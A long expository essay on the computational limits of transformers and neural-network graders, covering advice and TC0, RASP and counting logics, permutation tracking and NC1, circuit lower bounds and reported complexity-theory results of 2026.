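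This power comes entirely from the digits of the weights. *Some Structural Complexity Aspects of Neural Computation* (Balcázar, Gavaldà and colleagues, 1993) reports that the same networks solve only the problems in P when their weights are fractions. *Computational Power of Neural Networks* (Balcázar, Gavaldà and Siegelmann, 1997) finds a hierarchy of classes in between, in which a network's power grows with the amount of information in its weights. A 16-bit weight holds at most 16 bits of information.

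Constant-depth networks gain less from continuous values. In *On the Computational Power of Sigmoid versus Boolean Threshold Circuits*, Maass, Schnitger and Sontag replaced the all-or-nothing threshold gate with a smooth one. The smooth circuits compute the same Boolean functions as ordinary threshold circuits at polynomial size and any constant depth, provided the weights grow at most polynomially.

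### One network for every length

Advice may change with the length of the input, but a grader uses the same weights on ten instructions as on a thousand. A fixed string of any length can be built into the program, so it doesn't count as advice. This is why Merrill and Sabharwal could place a fixed transformer in uniform TC0, and why no single network with ordinary finite weights can decide the unary halting problem. A nonuniform family requires a sequence of separate networks.

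Even a sequence of networks falls short of advice in the strict sense if one program trains them all. Suppose a training program takes a length n, generates its own examples and outputs weights that work for that length. Running this program and then the network it produces decides the problem for every length, so the problem is decidable. If the training also takes only polynomial time, the problem is in P, and the weights only allow some of the work to be done before grading. That still saves a lot of computation when a network is trained once and grades a billion answers. Training data can also contain information that no program generated, such as people's judgements or physical measurements, and this information comes closest to advice in the strict sense.

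The difference between one program for all sizes and a separate program for each size also matters for the hardest problems, such as satisfiability, which asks whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. Arora and Barak (2007) open the circuits chapter of *Computational Complexity* with a quotation suggesting that P might differ from NP even if, for every size, a very short program quickly solves satisfiability for all formulas of that size. Siegelmann and Sontag thought it unlikely that their networks could solve such problems in polynomial time, because this would collapse almost the whole polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes built on NP.

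The same distinction applies to Fortnow's December post. He writes that proving P ≠ NP requires showing that every possible set of weights fails on a problem like finding 300 mutual friends. This is right if one network has to handle every input size. If each input size can have its own weights, showing that all of them fail would prove something stronger than P ≠ NP.

### The prompt as a second advice string

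A grader usually reads instructions along with the answer, and the instructions can also carry advice. Merrill and Sabharwal constructed a transformer with 2d layers that takes a description of any threshold circuit of depth d, followed by an input, and computes the circuit's output. The weights are the same for every such circuit.

The circuit description lists the gates in order, with a threshold and a set of pointers to earlier gates for each. The transformer uses two layers for each level of the circuit. In the first layer, each pointer retrieves the value of the gate it points to. In the second, each gate averages the values its pointers retrieved and compares the average with its threshold, which is expressed as a fraction of the gate's inputs.

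Three-bit parity illustrates the procedure. Gate A fires if at least one bit is on, gate B if at most one is, and gate C if all three are. The output gate fires if at least two of A, B and C do. On the input 101, the average of the bits is 2/3. A fires because this is at least 1/3, B does not because it is more than 1/3, and C does not because it is less than 1. The output gate averages 1, 0 and 0 and gets 1/3, which is below its threshold of 2/3, so the transformer rejects the input. If the prompt described a majority circuit instead, the same transformer would accept 101.

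Merrill and Sabharwal define a class, T/poly, for transformers that receive a polynomial-length advice string in their input, and their construction implies that T/poly contains all of nonuniform TC0. The prompt fits the definition of advice better than the weights do in one respect, because it can change and grow with the input length. But it is far smaller, since a prompt of 100,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 holds about 1.5 million bits, while the weights of the 8-billion-weight model hold 128 billion. A prompt counts as advice only if it is the same for every input of a given length. A marking scheme that applies to every answer of that length qualifies, but a worked solution to the problem at hand is a certificate because it depends on the input.

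A prompt cannot increase a transformer's depth. The pairing method for 1,000 instructions takes ten rounds of table lookup. At three levels of gates per lookup, the circuit has depth 30, so the transformer would need 60 layers, plus more to compare the result with the claim. Each doubling of the list would add six layers. The circuit written in the prompt would also need about 14 million AND gates for its 999 lookups. Merrill and Sabharwal chose their transformer's weights by hand, so we cannot infer from the theorem whether a trained grader follows instructions this exactly.

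### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

Another reader of Fortnow's 2025 post wondered whether some algorithm can find a TC0 circuit for a problem, or a good approximation to one, whenever such a circuit exists. If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, the answer is no.

The obstacle is finding accurate weights, not a shortage of examples. Suppose some setting of the 8 billion weights is perfect for a check. Any setting that errs on more than 1% of inputs has a chance below 0.99^m of getting m random examples all right. With 9 trillion examples, that chance is tiny even when summed over all 2^(1.28 × 10¹¹) settings, so any setting that fits all the examples is almost certainly at least 99% accurate. This is Adleman's counting argument again, with settings in place of inputs, and it gives no way of finding such a setting short of trying them all.

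Kharitonov's *Cryptographic Hardness of Distribution-specific Learning* proves that learning constant-depth threshold circuits is as hard as factoring Blum integers, which are products of two primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, such as 77. This holds even if the learner may choose inputs and ask for the right outputs, and only has to predict slightly better than a coin flip on random inputs.

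Suppose that a cipher turns an input and a secret key into one bit, and that a shallow threshold circuit with the key built in can compute it, but that the outputs look random to anyone without the key. A grader that has to decide whether a claimed bit is correct for a given input would be perfect if its weights contained the key. A training method that sees only graded examples has to predict the bit without the key, and doing so noticeably better than chance would mean breaking the cipher.

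A large quantum computer could factor quickly, which would undermine Kharitonov's assumption. Arunachalam, Grilo and Sundaram, in *Quantum hardness of learning shallow classical circuits*, show that TC0 is hard to learn on uniformly random inputs even for a quantum computer, under assumptions from cryptography designed to resist quantum attacks. All such assumptions look a little less safe than they did. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, expects some of the algorithms AI is now finding to break cryptosystems in use. If factoring turned out to be easy, Kharitonov's theorem would no longer be evidence that shallow circuits are hard to learn, though they might still be.

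The theorems are about the worst functions in TC0, which are designed to hide a secret. Permutation tracking has no secret, so anyone who knows the pairing method could write suitable weights by hand for a network with enough layers. Trained checkers still fail on checks like this one, often on inputs longer than those in training, and cryptography does not explain these failures.

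## Writing checks as counting logic and RASP programs

The circuit bound places every one-pass grader inside TC0, but it is hard to use for deciding whether a grader can perform a particular check. A single logical formula or short program can state a check for inputs of every length. Some of the languages for writing them can express exactly the checks that a certain kind of transformer can perform, so no transformer of that kind can perform a check that cannot be written in the language.

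### First-order logic over positions

This approach treats a string as a set of numbered positions, each holding a letter. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) gives the example aba, which has an a at positions 1 and 3 and a b at position 2. A first-order formula combines statements such as i < j and a(i), which means that position i holds an a. It can use "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬), and the quantifiers ∃i, "for some position i", and ∀i, "for every position i". For example, ∃i ∃j (i < j ∧ b(i) ∧ a(j)) is true if some b comes before some a.

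Each formula describes a family of constant-depth circuits. An ∃ becomes an OR gate with one input per position, and a ∀ becomes an AND gate. The example above becomes two layers of ORs over n² copies of a small test. Longer strings need gates with more inputs, but the number of layers depends only on the formula.

First-order logic needs a majority quantifier to reach TC0. The formula Mi φ(i) is true if φ holds for at least half of all positions. Barrington, Immerman and Straubing proved in *On Uniformity Within NC1* that first-order formulas with majority quantifiers define exactly the problems in DLOGTIME-uniform TC0. To turn a circuit into a formula, they represented each gate by a few positions and showed that a first-order formula can simulate the fast program that determines which gates are connected. This requires a test called BIT, which reads a single binary digit of a position's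 number. Majority quantifiers over pairs of positions can define BIT, as *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) notes. Without majority quantifiers, first-order logic with BIT defines uniform AC0.

Barrington and colleagues also studied quantifiers that multiply elements of a group, which raise the logic's power to uniform NC1. One such quantifier can combine all the rearrangements in a permutation-tracking check. Asking whether majority quantifiers can also do this is equivalent to asking whether TC0 equals NC1.

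### From a transformer to a sentence

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, proved that for every transformer with about log n bits of precision, there is a sentence in first-order logic with majority that gives the same verdict on inputs of every length. Their proof pads the threshold circuits for the network's components to the same size, a power of two. The leading binary digits of a gate's number then identify its component, and the remaining digits give its place within it. A program can therefore answer questions about single gates quickly enough for DLOGTIME uniformity, and the theorem of Barrington and colleagues guarantees that circuits with this uniformity have an equivalent sentence in the logic.

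The stricter uniformity implies, without relying on any conjecture, that these transformers cannot compute the permanent of a matrix of zeros and ones, which counts the ways to assign n workers to n jobs when each worker can do only some of the jobs. It also implies that integer division is one of the hardest problems that transformers can solve. For any such transformer and input, first-order formulas can define two whole numbers whose quotient has the transformer's verdict as one of its binary digits.

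The translation works in only one direction, and Merrill and Sabharwal believe that many sentences in this logic have no equivalent transformer. Writing a check as a sentence therefore proves that the check is in TC0, but not that a transformer can perform it.

### RASP

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language (RASP), a programming language whose operations imitate the parts of a transformer. A RASP program works on sequences of length n and on n-by-n tables of true and false values. It starts with the sequences `tokens`, which holds the input, and `indices`, which holds the position numbers from 0 to n − 1.

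Elementwise operations, such as adding two sequences or comparing them, correspond to the feedforward layers. Two further operations correspond to attention:

- `select` compares every pair of positions and marks which positions each one should read.
- `aggregate` gives each position the average of the values at the positions marked for it.

For instance, `select(indices, indices, <=)` marks each position and all positions before it. Aggregating the values 10, 20 and 30 with this table gives 10, 15 and 20. A derived operation, `selector_width`, counts the marked positions.

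RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input. Each `aggregate` is an attention head and must be in a later layer than its inputs, so the program shows how many layers are enough.

### A grader for sorted lists

Suppose that a grader receives a list of digits and must accept it if the digits never decrease. Writing x(i) for the digit at position i, the formula is:

¬∃i ∃j (i < j ∧ x(i) > x(j))

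The comparison x(i) > x(j) abbreviates an "or" of 45 cases, such as a 5 at i and a 3 at j. In RASP, with `select_all` marking every position for every other, the grader is:

```
earlier = select(indices, indices, <)
larger  = select(tokens, tokens, >)
bad     = selector_width(earlier and larger)
share   = aggregate(select_all, 1 if bad > 0 else 0)
accept  = (share == 0)
```

On the list 2 5 3 7, the formula is false because positions 2 and 3 hold a 5 followed by a 3. For each position, the program's `bad` variable counts the earlier digits that are larger, giving 0, 0, 1, 0. The share of bad positions is 1/4, so the program rejects. On 2 3 5 7, `bad` is zero everywhere, so the program accepts. The program uses one layer to count and another to average.

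### A grader for balanced brackets

A string of round brackets balances if no opening part of it contains more closing than opening brackets, and the two totals are equal. Majority quantifiers can define counts, so we can write #j≤i for the number of positions up to i with some property. A formula from Merrill and Sabharwal then becomes:

∀i (#j≤i [open(j)] ≥ #j≤i [close(j)]) ∧ Mi open(i) ∧ Mi close(i)

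The last two parts require at least half the brackets to be opening and at least half to be closing, so there must be exactly as many of each. The RASP program adapts one that Weiss and colleagues wrote for two kinds of brackets:

```
upto    = select(indices, indices, <=)
opens   = aggregate(upto, 1 if tokens == "(" else 0)
closes  = aggregate(upto, 1 if tokens == ")" else 0)
balance = opens - closes
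below   = aggregate(select_all, 1 if balance < 0 else 0)
last    = select(indices, length - 1, ==)
end     = aggregate(last, balance)
accept  = (below == 0) and (end == 0)
```

Because `aggregate` averages, `opens` and `closes` are shares instead of counts. Both have the same denominator at each position, so their difference still has the right sign. On the input `())(` the values are:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
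|---|---|---|---|---|
| token | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| opens | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| closes | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| balance | 1 | 0 | −1/3 | 0 |

The balance ends at 0 but is negative at position 3, so the program rejects. Both majority conditions hold, but the formula also fails at position 3, where there are two closing brackets and only one opening bracket so far. On `(())` the balance is 1, 1, 1/3, 0, and the program accepts. This grader also needs two layers.

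Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of the sizes their RASP programs implied, and on most tasks the best networks were more than 99% accurate. For reversing a string, removing one of the two layers cut the average accuracy from 99.9% to 23.1%. For sorting, removing a layer cut it only from 99.8% to 99.0%, apparently because a single layer can count how often each symbol occurs, which is enough when there are few symbols. A program therefore shows how many layers are enough for a task, but a different program may need fewer.

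### Compiling programs into weights

RASP is less restricted than a real transformer. Yang and Chiang (2024) point out in *Counting Like Transformers* that it allows arbitrary comparisons inside `select`, whereas attention can only multiply vectors, and that it assumes feedforward layers can compute any function. It also assumes averaging attention, which ordinary softmax may be unable to reproduce exactly.

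*Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns a subset of RASP into transformer weights. According to Yang and Chiang, the compiler restricts comparisons, needs a maximum input length and only approximates elementwise operations. The compiled networks are useful for testing interpretability methods because their algorithms are known in advance.

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) goes in the opposite direction, from transformers to programs. In one example, a one-layer, one-head transformer becomes a 13-line program that adds five terms to make a prediction. Pruning leaves only one term, which comes from an attention average over the tokens.

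### Hard attention and star-free languages

*Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) studies transformers whose heads each copy a single position. Their only information about position comes from a mask that stops each position from reading itself and the positions on one side of it, with the side depending on the head. These transformers have exactly the same power as a version of RASP restricted to true and false, and as first-order logic with order but without BIT or counting.

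The languages in this class are called star-free because a regular expression can describe them without the star, the operator for unlimited repetition. The language containing ab, abab, ababab and so on is star-free, because its strings are the ones that start with a, end with b and never have the same letter twice in a row. The language of strings made up only of an even number of a's is not star-free.

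The sorted-list check is star-free because its formula uses only order. Balanced brackets are star-free only if their nesting depth is limited. For nesting up to two levels, the program first marks every opening bracket immediately followed by its closing bracket. Setting these pairs aside in `(())(()())` leaves `()()`. Each remaining bracket then checks that its nearest remaining neighbour on the relevant side is of the opposite kind. Deeper nesting needs more rounds, so no fixed program handles every depth.

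### C-RASP and counting

C-RASP, which Yang and Chiang introduced, keeps the counting in RASP but drops the features that ordinary transformers may lack. A program can count the positions up to the current one that have some property, add and compare such counts, and combine the results with "and", "or" and "not". An equivalent logic, temporal counting logic, writes #[φ] for the number of positions so far where φ holds. The two graders become:

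- sorted, for a list of a's and b's: #[a ∧ #[b] ≥ 1] = 0
- balanced: #["("] = #[")"] ∧ #[ #[")"] > #["("] ] = 0

The first formula counts the a's that come after a b, and the second counts the places where closing brackets are ahead.

Every C-RASP program compiles into an ordinary softmax transformer that works on inputs of any length. An attention head that weights the positions it reads equally computes a count divided by the number of those positions, and feedforward layers do the comparisons. The number of layers is at most the depth to which the program nests its counts, which is two for both graders. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) adds that about two numbers per subformula at each position are enough.

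Yang and Chiang also translated fixed-precision transformers into C-RASP. C-RASP is therefore a lower bound on the expressive power of softmax transformers with unlimited precision and an upper bound on that of transformers with fixed precision. They suspect that C-RASP cannot express multiplication, which is in TC0, or even test for two a's in a row, which hard-attention transformers can do.

*On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) reports that C-RASP cannot express parity, another check in TC0, even with some added information about positions. The two-layer parity circuit has a separate gate for every possible number of ones, but a C-RASP program has the same few comparisons at every input length.

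This rules out permutation tracking too. If every instruction is either "do nothing" or "swap the first two", the objects end in their original order exactly when the number of swaps is even, so a program that tracks permutations could be used to compute parity. This result doesn't depend on TC0 and NC1 being different, but it covers only the transformers that C-RASP can describe. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) also calls C-RASP the most predictive account of which checks a trained transformer will still do correctly on longer inputs.

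### What rounding does to the match

Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, determined the exact expressive power of softmax transformers that round every number, including the attention weights, to fixed precision. Their model has no position information, and no position attends to itself. If a head spreads its attention over too many positions, every weight rounds to zero, so the network can count only up to a limit.

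It can still test whether something occurred earlier. Suppose a head looks for an earlier b but fails once there are more than a thousand of them. The network marks each b where this head succeeds. At most a thousand b's are marked, because the head fails after that, so a head in the next layer can search for a marked b without its weights vanishing. If either head succeeds, there is an earlier b.

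The resulting logic has a single operator for "at some earlier position", written ◇. For two letters, the sortedness check is ¬◇(a ∧ ◇b), evaluated just after the end of the string. The logic cannot check that brackets balance, even if they never nest, as in `()()()`. It corresponds to machines that read from left to right and never return to a state they have left. A sortedness checker moves from "only a's so far" to "a b has appeared" to "out of order", but a bracket checker has to go back and forth between "none open" and "one open". *Unique Hard Attention* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2025) showed that hard attention has this reduced power if ties always go to the leftmost position.

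Li and Cotterell trained transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. For each of the five languages inside the class, at least one of 15 runs was perfect, but no run was perfect for any of the seven languages outside it. However, the attention weights did not round to zero at these lengths, so the mechanism in the proof cannot explain the failures.

Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025), in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, rounded everything except the sums inside attention and the quantities that grow with them. With this change, transformers without position information match C-RASP exactly, and a network with k layers corresponds to programs with k nested counts.

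| Transformer | Language | Result | Sorted list | Balanced brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| softmax, about log n bits | first-order logic with majority | upper bound | yes | yes |
| softmax, unlimited precision | C-RASP | lower bound | yes | yes |
| softmax, rounded except inside attention | C-RASP | exact | yes | yes |
| hard attention | first-order logic with order | exact | yes | limited nesting only |
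| softmax, everything rounded | "at some earlier position" | exact | yes | no |

The last two columns show whether the language can express each check. The three exact results are for masked transformers without position encodings, but most deployed models have position encodings.

### A hierarchy inside constant depth

TC0 does not distinguish between constant depths, but the same work by Yang and colleagues shows that each extra layer of their transformers makes new checks possible. One example is checking whether a string consists of exactly k alternating blocks of a's and b's, starting with a. The string aabba has three blocks. A network needs at least k layers for this check, and k layers are enough. A list of a's and b's that contains both letters is sorted exactly when it has two such blocks, so even this simple check for sorting needs two layers.

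The proof removes one level of counting at a time. Reading a string traces a path on a grid, one step right for each a and one step up for each b. An innermost comparison, such as whether twice the number of a's is at most three times the number of b's, divides the grid along a straight line. A formula has finitely many of these lines, so a large enough grid contains a big rectangle that none of them crosses. We choose the start and end of the string so that the middle of the path stays inside this rectangle. The innermost comparisons never change there, so constants can replace them.

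After enough repetitions, one level of counting is left, and its result doesn't depend on the order of letters in the middle. But changing that order from b's then a's to a's then b's can add two blocks. The formula has the same truth value for both strings, so it is wrong about one of them.

Experiments matched the theory closely at small depths. The networks had to predict which letters could come next, an easier version of the task in which k layers should handle k + 2 blocks. A one-layer network scored 100% on three blocks and 22% on four, and a three-layer network scored 100% on five and 37% on six. The theory allows twelve blocks with ten layers, but the trained network scored only 62%.

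Counting blocks is hard for these networks because they cannot access the previous letter. If they could, they would only have to count the places where the letter changes. Yang and colleagues therefore used a different family of strings for transformers with common position encodings, and again each added layer increased what the network could recognize.

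## Checks believed to need more than constant depth

Constant-depth threshold circuits (TC0) can do some tasks that seem to need many steps, such as sorting a list. The circuit compares all pairs of items at once. For each item, it then counts the smaller items and any equal ones that come earlier, which is how many items go before it in the sorted list. In the list 5, 2, 9, 5, the last 5 has one smaller item and one earlier equal, so it goes third.

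Multiplication and division are also in TC0, so a one-pass grader could in principle check that 8,051 = 83 × 97, although finding the factors of a number with hundreds of digits is far harder. It could also check a claimed product of two matrices. For 100-by-100 matrices, the school method takes a million multiplications, but none of them depends on another. Better methods need fewer, and in November 2026 OpenAI proved that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4, meaning about n^2.25 operations for n-by-n matrices. Aaronson had never expected such a lower bound to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. The result concerns the amount of arithmetic, and the depth was already constant.

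Threshold circuits can multiply n numbers in constant depth by adding exponents, which works because the order of the factors doesn't matter. This method doesn't extend to long chains of matrices, where the order does matter. We can write a rearrangement of five objects as a 5-by-5 matrix with a single 1 in each row and column, so the permutation-tracking check amounts to verifying a product of n such matrices.

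The two checks also differ in how much the answer helps the grader. Given the factors of 8,051, the grader only has to do one multiplication, but given only the final order, it still has to do essentially the whole computation.

### Logic gates made of rearrangements

In 1989 David Barrington proved that permutation tracking is complete for NC1, which means that it belongs to NC1 and that every other problem in NC1 can be converted into it by a very simple translation. If TC0 circuits could track permutations, they could therefore solve every problem in NC1.

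The proof builds logic gates out of rearrangements. Take four instructions:

1. Move the last object to the front.
2. Send the objects in places 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 to places 3, 1, 5, 2, 4.
3. Undo instruction 1.
4. Undo instruction 2.

The four instructions change the row from A B C D E to E A B C D, then to A C E D B, then to C E D B A, and finally to D C A E B. Suppose instructions 1 and 3 are applied only if input bit p is 1, and instructions 2 and 4 only if input bit q is 1. Instruction 3 undoes instruction 1, and instruction 4 undoes instruction 2, so if either bit is 0, the row ends as it began. The final order is D C A E B exactly when both bits are 1, so a grader that can check whether the row ends in that order has computed p AND q.

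We nest gates by replacing an instruction with a list of instructions that has the same effect when some other gate outputs 1 and no effect otherwise. This always works because the final rearrangement, like instructions 1 and 2, moves all five objects around a single loop, and renaming the places turns any such loop into any other. A NOT gate needs one extra fixed rearrangement, which we can merge with the last instruction. Each level of gates multiplies the length of the list by four, so a circuit of depth 10 becomes about a million instructions. If the depth is c log n, the list has about n^(2c) instructions, which is polynomial in n.

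The construction fails with four objects or fewer, because nesting "do, do, undo, undo" a few times always leaves every object where it started. Constant-depth threshold circuits can track four objects. The difficulty with five comes from the ways they can be rearranged rather than the number of possible orders, since 120 orders are hardly more to remember than 24.

*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (William Merrill, Jackson Petty and Ashish Sabharwal, 2024) shows that the same problem arises in ordinary tasks. A Python program that only swaps variables is a list of rearrangements, and so is a story about people exchanging boxes. Chess positions are also hard to track if the record gives only the starting and finishing square of each move.

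### Formulas, networks and programs

Evaluating a logical formula, such as "a and not (b or c)", is also complete for NC1, as Samuel Buss showed in 1987. If the formula is nested 1,000 levels deep, working outwards from the innermost bracket takes 1,000 steps. A parallel method cuts out a piece containing between one third and two thirds of the formula. It evaluates the piece and, at the same time, evaluates the rest twice, once assuming that the piece is true and once that it is false. Then it picks the right result. Applying this repeatedly to a formula with 1,000 gates takes about 17 rounds. Buss proved that NC1 circuits can evaluate any formula they receive as input, including badly lopsided ones.

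Graph connectivity is the problem of deciding whether a path leads from one point of a network to another. It is complete for L if every link works in both directions, and for NL if links may be one-way. NL is a class between L and P whose programs have logarithmic memory but may also guess. The natural parallel method finds all pairs of points joined by one link, then all pairs joined by paths of at most two links, four, eight and so on. This takes ten rounds for 1,024 points, and one more each time the number of points doubles.

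Computing the output of a given circuit is P-complete, because the grid construction from the discussion of advice turns any polynomial-time program and its input into a circuit with the same output. Predicting a program's output within a stated number of steps is equally hard, if that number is at most polynomial in the length of the input. No known general method is much faster than running the program. The hardness depends on the program being part of the input, so a grader that is only ever given one program may face a much easier problem.

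| Problem | A claim to judge | Complete for |
|---|---|---|
| tracking five objects | "after these 1,000 swaps, x is 3" | NC1 |
| formula evaluation | "under these settings, the access rule lets Ada in" | NC1 |
| connectivity, two-way links | "these two offices are on the same network" | L |
| connectivity, one-way links | "this function can end up calling that one" | NL |
| program output | "this program prints 17 within 10,000 steps" | P |

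If a TC0 circuit family could decide any of these claims in general, TC0 would contain the whole class in the last column. Each claim comes without supporting material, such as a list of intermediate results or a path through the network, which can make the claim much easier to check.

### What the proofs establish

Some limits on uniform circuits are proven. Uniform TC0 lies inside L, the class of problems solvable with logarithmic memory, and the space hierarchy theorem shows that L is strictly smaller than PSPACE, the class solvable with polynomial memory. In one game, two players take turns setting the variables of a formula to true or false, and the first player wins if the formula comes out true. Deciding who wins under best play is PSPACE-complete, so it is outside uniform TC0. No fixed one-pass transformer with about log n bits of precision can therefore correctly judge claims about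 the winner for formulas of every size.

The permanent, which counts job assignments, is another proven case. Eric Allender showed in the 1990s that uniform TC0 circuits cannot compute it. If they could, a polynomial-time program could take a majority vote over exponentially many cases, and could evaluate a short stack of such votes by removing one layer at a time. Every problem in P would also be in uniform TC0, because counting solutions is at least as hard as any problem in P. Applying that result to exponentially longer inputs would turn every exponential-time computation into a short stack of majority votes, which a polynomial-time program could evaluate. But some exponential-time problems have no polynomial-time program, which is a contradiction.

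Allender's argument and the argument from memory both apply only to uniform circuits, meaning those with a simple description. Much less is known about non-uniform circuits. As of October 2025, nobody had proved that even NEXP contains a problem outside non-uniform TC0. In 2011, Ryan Williams proved this for a smaller class, ACC0, which has gates that count modulo a fixed number in place of threshold gates. He showed that a slightly faster way to test whether any input makes a circuit accept can be used to prove that such circuits cannot solve some hard problem. Extending his result to TC0 this way would require a similar speedup for threshold circuits of every constant depth.

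### Small polynomials

A proof that permutation tracking lies outside nonuniform TC0 has to rule out circuits of every constant depth and every polynomial size. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) describes how far the known bounds are from this. For depth two with unrestricted weights, the best lower bound on size is about n^2.5, ignoring logarithmic factors. For depth three, the best is about n^1.5 gates, from a 2016 paper by Daniel Kane and Ryan Williams, and nobody has proved a superpolynomial bound at that depth even for small weights. The exponential bound of Hajnal and colleagues for depth two depends on restricting the weights.

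Kane and Williams used a function of two inputs, x and y, in which x selects a function that is applied to y. For any collection of candidate functions that isn't exponentially large, some x selects a function that no candidate predicts much better than chance. Suppose a small depth-three circuit with a majority gate on top could compute this two-input function. Fixing most of the bits of y at random turns many gates in the bottom layer into constants. Because the top gate takes a majority vote over the second layer, some gate in that layer must still agree with the correct output noticeably more often than chance. But that gate now depends on few remaining bottom gates. There are fewer than exponentially many circuits of this kind, so some x selects a function that none of them predicts that well, which is a contradiction. The argument fails if the circuit has more than about n^1.5 gates,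 because too many bottom gates remain after the bits are fixed.

The neurons in real networks are often smooth, and *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* extends the n^1.5 bound to depth-three networks of smooth gates with polynomially bounded weights. However, these networks can compute parity with a number of wires proportional to n, which threshold circuits cannot do at any constant depth. A smooth gate can send the whole count of ones over a single wire, whereas a threshold gate sends only one bit.

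Cryptography helps explain why progress is slow. In *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, Krishnan and Mossel (2026) describe the natural proofs barrier, due to Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich. A natural proof uses a property that many functions have, that functions with small circuits lack, and that a program can test quickly from a function's truth table. The proof that polynomial-size AC0 circuits cannot compute parity is natural in this sense. For TC0, such a property would distinguish random functions from the pseudorandom functions that TC0 circuits can compute under standard cryptographic assumptions. Under those assumptions, then, no natural proof can separate TC0 from a larger class.

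Krishnan and Mossel prove that depth matters for networks with exact real outputs. Their example is a product in which each of n input bits determines whether to include the square root of a different prime. A network of constant width can compute this product in n + 1 layers by multiplying in one factor at a time. In a network of d layers and width w, every output is a sum of some of the roughly w^d path weights, where a path weight is the product of the weights along one route through the network. None of the 2ⁿ possible products is a sum of rational multiples of the others, so w^d must be at least proportional to 2ⁿ. With 1,000 bits and a width of about a million, the network needs around 50 layers.

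However, this hardness disappears when the product is rounded, because a TC0 circuit can compute its first N digits, for any polynomial N, by adding logarithms. Krishnan and Mossel also show that a similar result for networks that only accept or reject would yield the missing lower bound for TC0, because two ReLU units, the standard piecewise-linear neurons, can simulate a threshold gate.

### The results of 2026

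Several long-standing barriers in circuit complexity fell in the autumn of 2026, but none of these results separates TC0 from NC1.

VP ≠ VNP is the most famous of them. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of it on the same day. An algebraic circuit builds a polynomial by addition and multiplication. Anthropic proved that algebraic circuits for the permanent of an n-by-n matrix must have size at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c > 0, and OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds grow faster than every polynomial in n, but they are far below the size of the best known circuits, which is about 2ⁿ.

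These bounds don't carry over directly to Boolean circuits. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (Zhou, 2026) attributes this to a difference in what the circuits must compute. An algebraic circuit has to produce the right polynomial, whereas a Boolean circuit only has to give the right value when every input is 0 or 1. For example, x² and x are different polynomials, but they are equal on those inputs.

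Even a proof of the Boolean version of VP ≠ VNP would leave open whether TC0 circuits can track permutations. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity, this version would mean that polynomial-size circuits of depth about (log n)² cannot compute certain counting functions. The permanent would then lie outside nonuniform TC0, a major advance, but it would also lie outside NC1, so the proof would not separate the two classes. A proof of P ≠ NP would not separate them either.

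The first superlinear lower bound on general Boolean circuits for a problem in P is for a much simpler check, confirming that a list of 2^w words, each 2w bits long, contains no duplicates. Circuits of two-input gates that do this must have size at least N(log N)^η, up to a constant factor, where N is the input length and η is an unspecified positive constant. Zhou credits the bound to Weis, who derived it from a theorem of OpenAI's. Earlier bounds for problems in P reached only about 4N, and an earlier superlinear bound from OpenAI was for a problem in a much larger class.

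For w = 10, the list has 1,024 words and 523,776 pairs. A circuit whose gates take any number of inputs can compare all the pairs at once and confirm that none match, so the problem is in AC0. It needs slightly more than linear hardware but only constant depth. Because AC0 is contained in TC0, the problem cannot separate TC0 from any larger class.

OpenAI also improved the lower bounds for AC0 itself. At depth three, Håstad's method gives lower bounds on circuit size with exponents of about √n, and *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) reports the first improvement on this in four decades. A much stronger bound of the same type, with an exponent growing faster than n/log log n, would imply that some explicit function needs more than linear size in circuits of logarithmic depth, but it still wouldn't show that the function needs more than constant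 depth with threshold gates.

The separation of TC0 from NC1 therefore remains an assumption, as it was in January when *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* based its hardness result on it. The year's results also weaken the case for trusting such assumptions. Zhou describes the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that satisfiability takes time exponential in the number of variables. The new algorithms are only slightly faster than exponential, whereas putting permutation tracking in TC0 would make TC0 and NC1 equal. But researchers had believed the hypothesis for much the same reason that they believe TC0 is smaller than NC1, which is that decades of searching had found nothing better.

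### Unconditional limits for narrow transformers

Some limits on transformers can be proved without assuming a conjecture, because they depend on how much information attention can move. Suppose a grader is given a list of who manages whom, a list of where everyone works, and the claim that Ada's manager works in Oslo. With a single layer, the claim's position has to gather information from both lists at once, so the manager's identity can't guide what it gathers from the list of workplaces. That information must therefore be enough to check the claim for every possible manager.

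Binghui Peng, Srini Narayanan and Christos Papadimitriou proved a formal version of this in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024). With n people and n workplaces, the list of workplaces contains about n log n bits. A layer with H heads, each passing on d numbers and a total weight at p bits of precision, can gather at most H(d + 1)p bits, so it must sometimes fail if this is less than n log n. A layer that gathers 12,288 numbers of 16 bits, as in GPT-3, receives about 200,000 bits, while the list for 15,000 people contains about 208,000. A second layer removes the problem because the network can find the manager in one layer and look up the workplace in the next.

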